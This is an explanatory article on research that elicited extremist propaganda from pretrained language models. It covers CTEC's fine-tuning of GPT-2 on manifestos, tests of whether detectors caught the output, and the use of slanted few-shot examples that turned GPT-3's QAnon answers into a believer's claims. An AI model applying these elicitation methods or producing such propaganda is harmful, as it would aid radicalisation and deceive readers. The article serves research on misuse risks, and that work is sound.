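# Studies prompting pretrained language models to generate extremist propaganda

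## What is a pretrained language model, and what would count as extremist propaganda?

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a given text, and can write by picking such words one after another. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. Alignment training then teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. A pretrained model, also called a base model, has gone through only pretraining.

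Since 2019, researchers have tested whether pretrained language models will write extremist propaganda. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Other researchers asked specialists on extremism whether they could recognise generated text, and in 2022 a programmer released GPT-4chan, a model he had trained further on posts from a forum known for its racism. All this work bears on whether a capable model would avoid writing extremist propaganda if nobody had trained it to. The answer depends on what such a model does when it writes, what counts as propaganda, and which of several claims is at issue. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish between these claims.

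### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them, and for any text it receives (the prompt) it computes a probability for each one as the next token. The probability of a longer passage is then a product, as Radford, Wu and colleagues set out in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2. For a passage of tokens t₁ to tₙ:

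$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. For example, suppose "Moon" has probability 0.2 after the prompt "People went to the", and a full stop has probability 0.3 after "People went to the Moon". The continuation "Moon." then has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities (GPT-2 has 1.5 billion, GPT-3 175 billion), so that the tokens that really came next in the training documents become more probable. For a document of S tokens, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as the average of

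$$-\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{t=1}^{S-1}\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

over the whole collection. Nothing in this sum depends on whether a text is true, kind or lawful. A paragraph from a manifesto, if it is in the collection, contributes in the same way as a paragraph from an encyclopedia. In plain pretraining a judgement about content can enter only through the choice of documents.

*Ask ChatGPT* (2025) describes how a language model writes by sampling. The software draws the next word at random, with each word's chance proportional to its learned probability, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special token that marks the end. The same prompt therefore yields different texts on different runs, so one alarming output in an experiment shows that a model can produce such a text but gives almost no information about how often it does.

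### Why a pretrained model continues where a chatbot answers

In January 2022, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave reporters the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might well respond with similar requests, such as one to explain climate change to a six-year-old (Kahn, *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, 2022). On a web page, a line like that could easily be an item in a list of exercises, in which case more items are a good prediction. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had given alignment training, answered with a sentence or two about people going to the Moon and taking pictures (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022).

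A pretrained model treats a request for propaganda as the opening of a document, which could continue with a news report, a forum moderator's rebuke, or the propaganda itself. So we can't conclude that the model avoids propaganda because it failed to produce some, or that it was obeying the request because it did.

Experimenters prompt a pretrained model by giving it the beginning of the kind of document they want. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of where chatbots' default character comes from, gave pretrained models openings such as "My job is to" and examined how they continued the sentence. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) supplied a conversation up to the point where the next person speaks, with no instructions.

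The older models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, have one advantage as evidence because they were trained before the web held a great deal of chatbot output. They are therefore closer to a test of what pretraining on human writing alone does. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that the training data of recent base models like Llama and Mistral may include chatbot output. These models may have learned some chatbot behavior by imitation, perhaps including refusals.

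### Prompting, fine-tuning and alignment training

Researchers can get a pretrained model to produce the Moon explanation in several ways, and what an experiment can show depends on which one they use.

Prompting does not change a model's weights. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only the request. In few-shot prompting, it first receives some worked examples. The prompt might contain a request to explain rain to a six-year-old and a suitable explanation, then the same for magnets, and finally the request about the Moon. The examples make an explanation by far the most likely continuation. Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could process at once. Few-shot performance rose faster with model size than zero-shot performance did,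 but they called it an important open issue whether the model learns something new from the examples or only recognises a pattern from pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts. It changes the model's weights, so it affects the response to every prompt. If a developer fine-tuned a model on several thousand pages of a children's encyclopedia, even a prompt that only mentioned the Moon would tend to produce short sentences and simple words. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. Fine-tuning also adds new material to the model, so anyone who fine-tunes a model on one kind of writing and gets that kind back has to ask how much of it the model could already produce.

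Alignment training is fine-tuning for a particular purpose. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT with the help of 40 contractors. The contractors wrote example answers to prompts (for the Moon request, a short explanation suitable for a child), and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers. In this kind of training, usually only the answer's tokens count towards the sum being optimized, and the user's words serve as context, as the formulas in *Recurrent Looped Transformer* show. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The first step used about 13,000 prompts,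 the second 33,000 and the third 31,000.

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many. Yet turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing and data used in pretraining, and OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) similarly proposes that current systems learn to simulate many different characters in pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. If that is right, a pretrained model can also simulate a writer of extremist manifestos, provided its training documents contained enough of that kind of writing.

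Alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful to a propagandist, and to refuse harmful requests, which makes it less useful. A model without this training might reply to a request with a list of exercises instead of carrying it out. OpenAI warned in 2022 that InstructGPT might be easier to misuse because it followed instructions better, and that training models to refuse reliably was still an open problem. A study of pretrained models examines what they generate without either kind of training.

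### What counts as extremist propaganda

Many researchers start from J. M. Berger's definition in *Extremism* (2018). Berger defines extremism as the belief that an in-group cannot succeed or survive unless it takes hostile action against an out-group, whatever the circumstances. An in-group is the set of people who share an identity, such as a religion, race or nationality, and an out-group is a set of people excluded from that identity. Hostile action ranges from verbal attacks and discrimination to genocide, and Berger calls the belief violent extremism when it requires violence. Because extremists see hostile action as always necessary, the definition excludes ordinary rivals such as political parties and firms, which can beat each other without persecuting anyone. Disapproving of a religion because of its beliefs is not extremist under this definition, but demanding the arrest or deportation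 of all its followers is.

Baele and Brace (2024), in *AI Extremism*, a survey of how extremists use or could use AI, adopt Berger's definition but restate it more loosely, as a worldview with highly essentialised and antagonistic group identities. Their version omits the need for hostile action, so a bitter model output about "them" that calls for no action would count as extremist under their definition but not under Berger's. They add that propaganda typically tells a black-and-white story that praises the in-group and castigates the out-groups.

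Extremist propaganda is text meant to win support for an ideology that sets an in-group against an enemy group and justifies hostile or violent action. This definition is awkward to apply to generated text, because any intention belongs to the person who prompts the model or posts the result. A judge who sees only the text has to ask whether it would serve such a purpose.

Toxicity differs from propaganda. It is the degree to which a text is rude, hateful or threatening, usually as scored by an automatic classifier. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. That figure is a poor guide to how much propaganda the models would produce. A string of insults under a football video is toxic but wins no one over to a cause, while a courteous essay arguing that a minority must leave the country may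 be highly effective propaganda and still get a low toxicity score.

Hate speech is roughly speech that attacks or demeans people for a characteristic such as ethnicity or religion, though legal definitions vary by country. It overlaps heavily with extremist propaganda, but a slur doesn't promote a political programme, and hate-speech rules may not cover propaganda that advocates killing officials or landowners.

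Factual writing about extremism should also not count as propaganda. A model that names a group's founder and summarises its doctrine is showing knowledge that historians and moderators also need. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked GPT-3 plain questions about extremist movements and got mostly neutral answers of this kind.

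A text has ideological coherence if its claims, enemies and conclusions fit one doctrine and do not contradict each other. A fluent text can still lack coherence, for example if it blames a disaster on one enemy at the start and on that enemy's opponents at the end. Coherent texts can also be false, as most conspiracy theories are. Judging coherence requires knowledge of the doctrine, and Baele and Brace point out that extremist communities often write in an in-group language that a general-purpose model may fail to reproduce.

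### Four claims and their tests

The claim that language models produce extremist propaganda can mean that a model is able to write it, that it does so when given examples, that it does so without being asked, or that the text it writes influences readers.

One clear success is enough to show that a model can produce extremist propaganda. The experimenter may fine-tune the model, choose prompts freely and discard failures. CTEC's work with GPT-2, which involved training the model on manifestos, is an example of this approach. The main thing to rule out is memorisation, where a model reproduces passages of its training data word for word or nearly so. Even if memorisation is ruled out, success with a fine-tuned model is weak evidence of how readily the model would write such text without the extra training.

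Few-shot prompting can test whether a model writes propaganda when given examples. The experimenter keeps the weights fixed and gives the model the same requests with and without slanted examples. McGuffie and Newhouse did this with GPT-3 on a small scale. A good test repeats each prompt many times and reports how often the model writes propaganda. It also tries neutral examples and examples with other slants, because if the model follows those just as often, the test hasn't shown that it is especially prone to follow extremist ones.

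Testing the claim that models write propaganda unasked requires ordinary prompts and a large sample, because the result is again a rate and may be very small. OpenAI's researchers ran roughly this kind of test on prompts from customers, comparing GPT-3 with InstructGPT. They counted outputs that contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group or encouraged abuse, and found the rate equally low for both models. None of those categories is propaganda in the sense above, so the comparison only partly answers whether models write propaganda unasked.

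Prompting a model cannot show whether its output persuades readers. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to read generated propaganda and others to read something else, then measure whether their opinions changed. Researchers have more often measured credibility, meaning how often readers take a generated text for a genuine one. Brown and colleagues, for instance, found that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But a reader may believe a leaflet is authentic and still not be persuaded by it, and propagandists may use material that is obviously artificial. Baele and Brace describe the AI-generated pictures that circulated on far-right accounts around the Dublin riots of November 2023 as clearly fake but intended to raise morale. McGuffie and Newhouse headed one part of their paper "Output Reveals Radicalization Efficacy", but they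 had compared GPT-3's texts with mechanisms from research on radicalisation and had not tested them on readers. They ended by calling for a survey to find out whether people would believe such texts and whether the texts would affect them.

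## What did Middlebury researchers get from GPT-2 by training it on manifestos?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first refused to publish the full model, releasing only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the abuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam. The list did not include extremist propaganda. In May OpenAI announced a staged release, with larger versions to be published some months apart so that people could study each one before the next appeared. It published a version with 355 million weights that month, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

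Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that the academic response to OpenAI's caution had been largely negative. Critics held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention.

CTEC was one of four research groups that OpenAI enlisted to study the larger versions of GPT-2. The others, at Cornell, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, worked on credibility, bias and detection. When CTEC announced the partnership, its researcher Alex Newhouse said the team was investigating how extremists "may fine-tune language models" to expand their propaganda and recruitment. From the outset, the experiment focused much more on what extremists could produce by fine-tuning GPT-2 than on what the model would write without fine-tuning.

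Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie finished their report, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, in October 2019. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reprinted it as an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's account of its staged release of GPT-2.

### Four collections, four models

Newhouse and colleagues imagined an extremist group that fine-tunes a model on its own long texts, then uses it to win recruits and to signal to existing members by inserting very extreme text into ordinary conversations. They pointed out that people who flood comment sections may not care much about content, as long as a post roughly answers the one above it and supports their side. Fairly sloppy text would be good enough for that, so text that fails a test of ideological coherence can still be useful to a propagandist.

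They assembled a collection of texts for each of four ideologies:

| Ideology | Training texts |
|---|---|
| White supremacist right-wing extremism | Manifestos by five men who carried out or attempted mass shootings |
| Jihadist Islamism | Several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, in English translation |
| Anarchism | Lesser-known manifestos and articles, including 22 issues of a radical environmentalist magazine, and an introductory book |
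| Marxist-Leninism | Works by Lenin and Mao, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book*, and a 1988 treatise from Peru's Shining Path |

The training collections differ in genre and ideology. The right-wing texts are attackers' justifications for killing, while much of the Marxist-Leninist collection is political theory that university students read. If one model's output is more violent or more orderly than another's, genre may explain the difference just as well as ideology does.

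The team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. (The methodology section doesn't give the model's size.) They then prompted every copy with the same unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. They used the last sentence of the output as the next prompt, repeated this three times, and joined the four pieces into one text. Each copy produced about 50 of these chained texts, plus several dozen samples without a prompt.

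The chain was meant to test how well GPT-2 retained information over a longer text. It was an odd test, because at each join the model received only a single sentence and could not see the earlier text. Some contradictions between the start and end of a text may therefore come from the procedure. Where a text did stay on its subject across all the joins, that must have been due mostly to the fine-tuned weights.

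The opening is neutral between ideologies, but it does prompt the model for a threat, so it would be a strange way to begin something like a recipe blog.

### Epochs or steps?

According to the report, the team limited each model's training to 500 epochs, or complete passes through the training texts, to prevent overfitting. A model overfits when it learns its training texts so closely that it recites them instead of writing new text in the same manner. But 500 passes through a handful of manifestos would normally cause overfitting.

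The number makes more sense as a count of steps. A step is one update of the weights using a small batch of text. Suppose a collection held 500,000 tokens and each step used 1,000 of them. Then 500 steps would be one pass through the collection, while 500 epochs would take 250,000 steps.

The outputs also suggest the lighter training. A model trained on the same anarchist magazine 500 times would probably echo its prose, yet the anarchist sample in the report resembles a column on economics. This is only an inference from published samples, and "epochs" may be correct. If so, memorisation is a serious worry, and the report describes no search of the outputs for copied passages. The researchers did trace part of one right-wing output to a section of an attacker's manifesto, though they described it as based on that section and not as a copy.

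### Measuring ideology by counting words

Newhouse and colleagues acknowledged that scoring ideology with a number is hard and often imprecise, so they measured proxies. The first was tf-idf, short for "term frequency-inverse document frequency", a standard way to find the words that set one document apart from others. They don't give their exact formula, but a common version for a word *w* in a document *d* is

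$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\frac{\text{occurrences of } w \text{ in } d}{\text{number of words in } d}\times\ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where *N* is the number of documents in the comparison and *n_w* is the number that contain the word. The first factor is large for words that a document uses often. The second is zero for words that every document uses.

In an invented example, one of four political movements blames millers for ruining a river, and only its writings contain the words "millers" and "river". A model trained on those writings generates the sentence, "The millers ruined the river, so the millers must go." "Millers" makes up two of the ten words and occurs in one of the four collections, so its score is 0.2 × ln 4, or about 0.28. "River" scores 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. "The" occurs in all four collections and scores zero.

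Suppose the model writes, "The millers ruined the river, yet the millers harmed nothing." This sentence contradicts itself and clears the movement's chief enemy of blame. But like the earlier sentence, it has ten words, including "millers" twice and "river" once. If the other words occur in all four collections, the two sentences get identical scores, and both appear perfectly faithful to the doctrine.

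The team listed the ten most distinctive terms for each fine-tuned model and compared them with those of its source texts. The models had picked up the vocabulary of their sources. The same analysis of GPT-2 without fine-tuning produced terms from a wide range of topics, so fine-tuning had clearly changed what the model wrote about. But as the millers show, the method can't establish what position the model took.

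The second proxy was clustering by latent semantic analysis, which places texts near each other when they use words that tend to occur together. The team made it assign every output to one of four topics, and the outputs clustered clearly by ideology. Almost any sorting by vocabulary would separate the outputs of a model trained on speeches full of Arabic religious terms from those of a model trained on Lenin's writing on capitalism. The method also had no category for a text that belonged to no ideology. A denunciation of the Islamic State written in the group's own vocabulary would land in the jihadist cluster.

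For a third check, the team used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that appear together. The algorithm identified the topics without labels showing which model had generated each text. The authors saw a clear division, with right-wing extremism "the only topic not immediately apparent".

Their word lists support less than that. LDA recovered two of the four ideologies, the two with the most unusual vocabulary. One topic is plainly Marxist-Leninist (imperialism, proletariat, bourgeoisie) and another is plainly jihadist. A third consists almost entirely of everyday words such as "say", "time" and "make". The fourth has "European" and "nation" but also "anarchist", so it seems to mix the two remaining ideologies.

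Researchers now have better tools for recognising extremist text. On *Tools & Code*, a page he last updated in April 2026, Newhouse lists a classifier for extremist content in political discussion with an F1 score of 94% (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Such a classifier learns from labelled examples and can use more than isolated keywords. But it is still designed to recognise extremist content, and incoherent text can be recognisably extremist.

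### Reading the samples

The researchers read the outputs and concluded that they divided clearly along ideological lines, with arguments fairly consistent with the source texts and only "a small number of inconsistencies". They gave no count, but they printed one sample per ideology and one further right-wing text, enough for a reader to form a view.

The anarchist sample describes inequality as the greatest danger. It cites a survey, compares countries by a standard measure of income inequality, and begins what it calls the usual leftist critique of capitalism. It puts Canada in "close second" to the United States, but the gap it gives between them is enormous on that scale. Apart from such errors, a mainstream newspaper could have published most of the sample. It doesn't call for abolishing the state or identify an enemy to fight, and it doesn't meet the definition of extremist propaganda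 used so far.

The jihadist sample has the opposite problem. It uses the right terms and urges readers to support and travel to the caliphate, so its purpose as propaganda is clear. But the grammar breaks down in the first sentence, and several phrases are meaningless. Near the end, the text lists some men, including al-Baghdadi, and says there is no good in them or their followers. Al-Baghdadi led the Islamic State, and the model was fine-tuned only on his speeches. A tf-idf analysis would still count his name as evidence of loyalty to the doctrine.

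In the main right-wing sample, the speaker identifies Islam as the threat and returns to it at the end. In between, he denies being a racist, wishes other races well, hopes his own will be powerful in the future, and makes hard-to-follow remarks about fighting. Real manifestos also ramble and contain denials of racism, so this sample may be a better imitation than it first appears.

The authors offered the additional right-wing text as an example of inconsistency. Several lines present a radical-left argument that Christianity is an oppressive power the left must destroy, before the text returns to hostility towards Islam. The authors explain, convincingly, that one of the manifestos sets out opponents' arguments in order to rebut them, and that the model had learned the arguments without learning whose they were. Next-token prediction trains a model to continue such a passage plausibly.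 If the cue that marks it as an opponent's view is too far back or missing, the continuation may stay in the opponent's voice.

The Marxist-Leninist sample is the best of the set. It keeps to one theme, the danger of positions that run against the interests of the workers' movement, and it sounds like a resolution from a small party's congress. But one tangled sentence appears to describe bringing revolutionary ideas into the workers' movement from outside as misguided, which is nearly the opposite of what Lenin taught. The sentence could be read another way, and a reader who doesn't know Leninism probably wouldn't notice the apparent contradiction.

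Nobody outside the team can tell how typical these five texts are of the 200 or so the models produced. If the authors picked good examples, as people usually do, the rest were probably worse. The samples support the claim that fine-tuned GPT-2 could write about an extremist movement's subjects in its vocabulary, but they are much weaker evidence that its writing could stay consistent with a doctrine.

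The 2019 team did not ask any readers whether GPT-2's texts convinced them, but McGuffie and Newhouse wrote in 2020 that the investigation had found the model could be trained to produce "convincing extremist manifestos". The team's report left two studies for future work: a survey of experts and non-experts, and a close analysis by linguists looking for contradictions and other signs of machine authorship. Solaiman and colleagues also credit CTEC with confirming that fine-tuning on narrow collections tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human, but the printed report contains no test of that. Evidence from readers came only later, when *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?* reported expert ratings of synthetic extremist prose from a different workflow.

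### Could a detector recognise the output?

CTEC also tested whether software could detect the generated texts. It used Grover, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington that writes fake news and classifies text as human or machine-written. Grover had received no examples of the fine-tuned models' output. Its developers had warned that it could do badly without such examples, though it improved quickly with even a few.

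Grover was much less accurate on output from the fine-tuned models than on ordinary GPT-2 output, and it labelled only a small percentage of the fine-tuned output as machine-made. It labelled nearly all the human texts correctly. The researchers called these initial results from a small sample.

Other results in Solaiman and colleagues suggest that extremist content was not the cause. OpenAI tested a simple detector that relied on the original GPT-2's word probabilities, and its accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76% after the company fine-tuned the generating model on Amazon reviews. Fine-tuning changes which words a model chooses, so a detector based on the original model becomes less accurate. The effect varies, however. Another team fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 to write fake reviews, and Grover identified the Amazon ones with 97% accuracy.

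Newhouse and colleagues took some reassurance from their result. They argued that if a detector almost never flags human writing, then flagging even one or two percent of a single network's posts would justify suspicion that the network was using a language model. The argument is sound if false alarms are rare enough. Suppose the detector flags 2% of generated posts and 0.1% of human ones. It would flag about 20 posts in a network of a thousand generated posts and about one in a network of a thousand human posts, so an analyst could easily tell the two apart. If the detector also flags 2% of human posts, the flags can't help distinguish the networks, even though the detector still labels 98% of human text correctly.

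CTEC's test was too small to measure the detector's false-alarm rate, and any reassurance from the test depends on that rate. If a researcher tested 50 human texts and saw no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 6% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). OpenAI estimated in August 2019 that a detector in real use would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy across many kinds of generated text.

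### Why OpenAI published the full model anyway

In August, OpenAI said a partner's finding could change its plan to release the largest version of GPT‑2. It released that version in November and listed CTEC's result in the announcement under the heading "GPT‑2 can be fine-tuned for misuse".

OpenAI gave more weight to other evidence. Researchers at Cornell had asked 200 people per model to rate the credibility of generated news stories about the seizure of a North Korean ship. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was small and the 774-million-parameter version was already public, the company reasoned that releasing the full model would add little risk. It also expected that determined groups could build a similar model themselves.

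CTEC's work wasn't evidence for or against that reasoning, because the team had not compared models of different sizes. Ratings of news stories are also weak evidence about manifestos. A larger model might write news no more believable than a smaller model's and still be noticeably better at sticking to a doctrine over several paragraphs, which the published samples fail to do.

OpenAI had also been watching online forums, including some with a history of organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report that people there had discussed misusing GPT-2 but showed little technical understanding, and that the talk had declined by mid-May. They found no sign of anyone writing code to misuse the model, but noted that states and other skilled groups would be harder to observe. CTEC predicted that sophisticated language models would probably become one of the main tools extremists use to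 spread information. This is compatible with OpenAI's findings, which described 2019 rather than the future, but newspaper readers mostly saw CTEC's view. *AI deemed 'too dangerous to release' makes it out into the world* (Griffin, 2019) said that extremists could use the model to automatically generate long texts promoting white supremacy.

### From the fine-tuned models back to GPT-2

In CTEC's models, the grammar and the ability to write at length on a theme presumably came from pretraining, since a few books and manifestos are far too little text to teach English. The choice of enemies and the special vocabulary seem to come from the four collections. The samples fit this division fairly well. The anarchist sample is fluent but has almost none of the doctrine, while the jihadist sample has plenty of the vocabulary but poor grammar. The Marxist-Leninist sample has both the fluency and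 the ideological content, but the web already has a great deal of writing on its subject.

The only direct evidence about GPT-2 without fine-tuning is the keyword comparison, in which its terms ranged over many topics. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 would not produce extremist text when asked about dangers to the world, because a few extremist texts among many harmless ones might not change a list of the most distinctive words.

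The comparison also doesn't show what the original GPT-2 would have written after a more slanted opening. OpenAI called the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it receives. The company estimated that it produced reasonable samples about half the time on subjects common in its training data, and said it could do poorly on technical or esoteric ones. A long extract from a manifesto might therefore have been enough to get more of the same from the original model, at least for a widely discussed ideology, but the CTEC report doesn't describe trying this.

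The experiment also lacked an easy control, a fifth copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on a harmless collection of similar size, such as sermons or gardening manuals. If that copy had learned the vocabulary of its texts just as quickly, there would be no reason to think GPT-2 was especially good at learning manifestos. OpenAI's fine-tuning on Amazon reviews suggests that it would have learned just as quickly.

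McGuffie and Newhouse later noted that fine-tuning took hours without advanced hardware, and that a model trained for one ideology could not easily be switched to another. To avoid that work, a propagandist would need a model that could take its ideology from the prompt.

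## What did GPT-3 write when given a few extremist examples?

In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected users through an API, which lets outside programs send text to the model on the company's servers and receive a continuation. OpenAI explained on its page about the API that the service tries to match the pattern of the prompt, and that users could "program" it with a few examples. The company said it would cut off anyone who used the service for radicalisation.

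McGuffie and Newhouse got access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API Academic Access Program and published their report in September 2020. Because OpenAI had not yet built InstructGPT and they did not fine-tune GPT-3, their study comes much closer than the GPT-2 experiment to testing what a model can write after pretraining only.

### Twelve hours against a few seconds

Fine-tuning GPT-2 had taken the researchers 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine, chosen to match the resources of a group without state backing. The resulting model answered most prompts with radical text, but always in the tone and grammar of a manifesto. With GPT-3, they supplied a few posts or paragraphs and got the text they wanted within seconds. They put the gain in speed at "several magnitudes", which is a fair description of the machine time, since eleven hours is about 8,000 times as long as five seconds.

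Besides the machine time, both studies needed someone to find and select extremist texts, and neither report includes those hours. McGuffie and Newhouse acknowledge that GPT-3 also needed enterprise-scale hardware. CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, a guide from a British centre for research on security threats, puts the cost of developing the model at more than $15 million, excluding salaries. Only people to whom OpenAI gave access could use GPT-3 to save effort, so McGuffie and Newhouse worried about copies of the model without OpenAI's controls.

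They also saw it as an advantage that GPT-3, unlike the fine-tuned models, was not tied to one ideology. But they published no Islamist output from it, and nearly all their prompts came from the far right or from QAnon.

To avoid cherry-picking, the researchers took every printed example from the first or second attempt at running a prompt. This makes a very low success rate unlikely, provided they didn't try other prompts and leave them out. If GPT-3 produced the desired kind of text only one time in ten, the chance of at least one success in two attempts would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and the chance of this happening for all four of the study's few-shot prompts would be about 0.1%. If it succeeded half the time, the chance for all four prompts would be 32%. The paper doesn't give the number of prompts tried. It does mention that the quality of the forum threads depended on the "hyperparameters",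 the settings that control sampling, so some settings presumably worked less well.

### Plain questions, plain answers

The researchers first asked GPT-3 about extremist and armed groups without giving it any slanted examples. Given an opening about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, GPT-3 wrote most of an interview, including some of the questions. The researchers described its information as generally correct. They also described its output on the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi group, as highly accurate.

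Some of these answers contain serious errors. GPT-3 described Wagner's commander, Dmitry Utkin, as a member of the Russian parliament and a former deputy to the head of Chechnya. Utkin never held either position. He had been a special forces officer in military intelligence, and GPT-3 seems to have combined that with parts of other men's careers. It also described the author of a book revered by Atomwaffen as leader of the American Nazi Party, a position he never held.

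QAnon is a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts on the forum 4chan in October 2017. The poster, "Q", claimed access to government secrets, and followers believed that Donald Trump was fighting a secret group of elites who abused children. GPT-3 answered questions about QAnon soberly and wrote that there was no evidence for Q's claimed position. But it attributed to Q the story that John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death in 1999, which came from followers and which Q had denied.

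The paper mentions none of these errors. Dates and offices are the easiest part of the output to check, so its broader judgement that GPT-3 reproduces extremist doctrine accurately deserves some caution.

### The QAnon test

In the paper's most informative experiment, the researchers asked GPT-3 the same questions about QAnon twice. The second time, they preceded the questions with three question-and-answer pairs written in a believer's voice, about humanity's enemies, a prophesied day of mass arrests and executions, and the identity of Q. Because the question about Q's identity was now one of the examples, five questions were left to compare.

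| Subject of the question | Without slanted examples | After three slanted examples |
|---|---|---|
| Is Q a military intelligence official? | There is no evidence for it | Yes, a senior insider |
| What is QAnon about? | Cryptic posts with predictions about politicians | Exposing a secret ruling group |
| What does QAnon say about John F. Kennedy Jr.? | It says he faked his death | His enemies murdered him |
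| What does QAnon say the Rothschilds, a Jewish banking family, want? | It says they want to destroy the United States | They want a world war |
| Is QAnon antisemitic? | Q has posted antisemitic comments | No |

With the examples, all five of GPT-3's answers changed to a believer's point of view. The most consistent change was in whether GPT-3 attributed claims to others or stated them as fact. When writing about the Rothschilds without the examples, it attributed an antisemitic conspiracy claim to QAnon, but with the examples it stated a similar claim as fact.

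GPT-3 copied some of this from the examples. Its answer about military intelligence repeats the third example word for word after the opening "Yes", and its answer about QAnon's purpose recombines phrases from the examples. But the examples did not mention Kennedy or a world war, so GPT-3 must have drawn on its pretraining for those. The researchers then asked seven more questions, and the answers included more doctrine that was not in the examples, such as false claims that vaccines are a means of sterilising people.

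McGuffie and Newhouse concluded that they had built an "ideologically consistent question-answering system" that combined GPT-3's knowledge of what QAnon believes with the community's worldview. The answers about Kennedy fit this conclusion poorly, because GPT-3 did not simply restate as its own the beliefs it had attributed to QAnon. In the first run, it wrote that QAnon says he is alive and in hiding, but in the second, writing as a believer, it wrote that he had been murdered. Both stories circulated among followers, so a reader of the second run would notice nothing wrong.

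GPT-3 slipped out of the QAnon view more clearly in the additional questions. When the researchers asked about adrenochrome, it gave a roughly chemical definition. Adrenochrome is a real compound that forms when adrenaline oxidises, and in QAnon mythology the elites harvest it from children. GPT-3 supplied the myth only when the next question referred to "the cabal". Several of the other questions also assumed part of the doctrine. One asked who was going to carry out the sterilisation that GPT-3 had just described, and another asked for further accomplices of people whom the examples had already named as villains. Answers that accept the premises of such questions are weak evidence of a deep slant. The answer about whether to get vaccinated is better evidence, because it was slanted even though the question was neutral.

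The answers are also not independent. If the researchers asked the questions one after another in a single document, as the layout suggests, each answer became part of the prompt for the next. Sober answers in the first run would then have made further sober answers more likely, just as conspiratorial answers made further conspiratorial ones more likely. It may be better to count the test as one comparison between two documents than as five comparisons between answers.

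It is also doubtful whether the output was extremist propaganda in the sense of text that justifies hostile or violent action. It contained accusations of monstrous crimes against named enemies, but the printed answers included no calls to punish anyone. The arrests and executions appeared in an example the researchers supplied.

The basic result probably doesn't depend on the researchers' particular questions. A team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) later had GPT-3 write messages in the style of Q and found it very good at this, according to CSET's *The Next QAnon Conspiracy Could Be Created by Robots*.

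### Inferring where a text comes from

The three examples changed GPT-3's output substantially without changing its weights. Researchers call this use of examples in a prompt in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the model in effect infers what kind of document the prompt comes from.

Their starting point is that documents hang together. A biography on Wikipedia typically goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that has recognised the document as a biography will predict its next words better. Pretraining therefore rewards inferring a hidden property of the whole document, which they call its concept. If we treat the concept as the source *s* of a text, such as an encyclopedia or an extremist forum, their central equation becomes

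$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{s}p(\text{output}\mid s,\text{prompt})\;p(s\mid\text{prompt})$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each source would say next, weighted by how probable that source is given the prompt. Examples change these probabilities, which are separate from the weights stored in the model.

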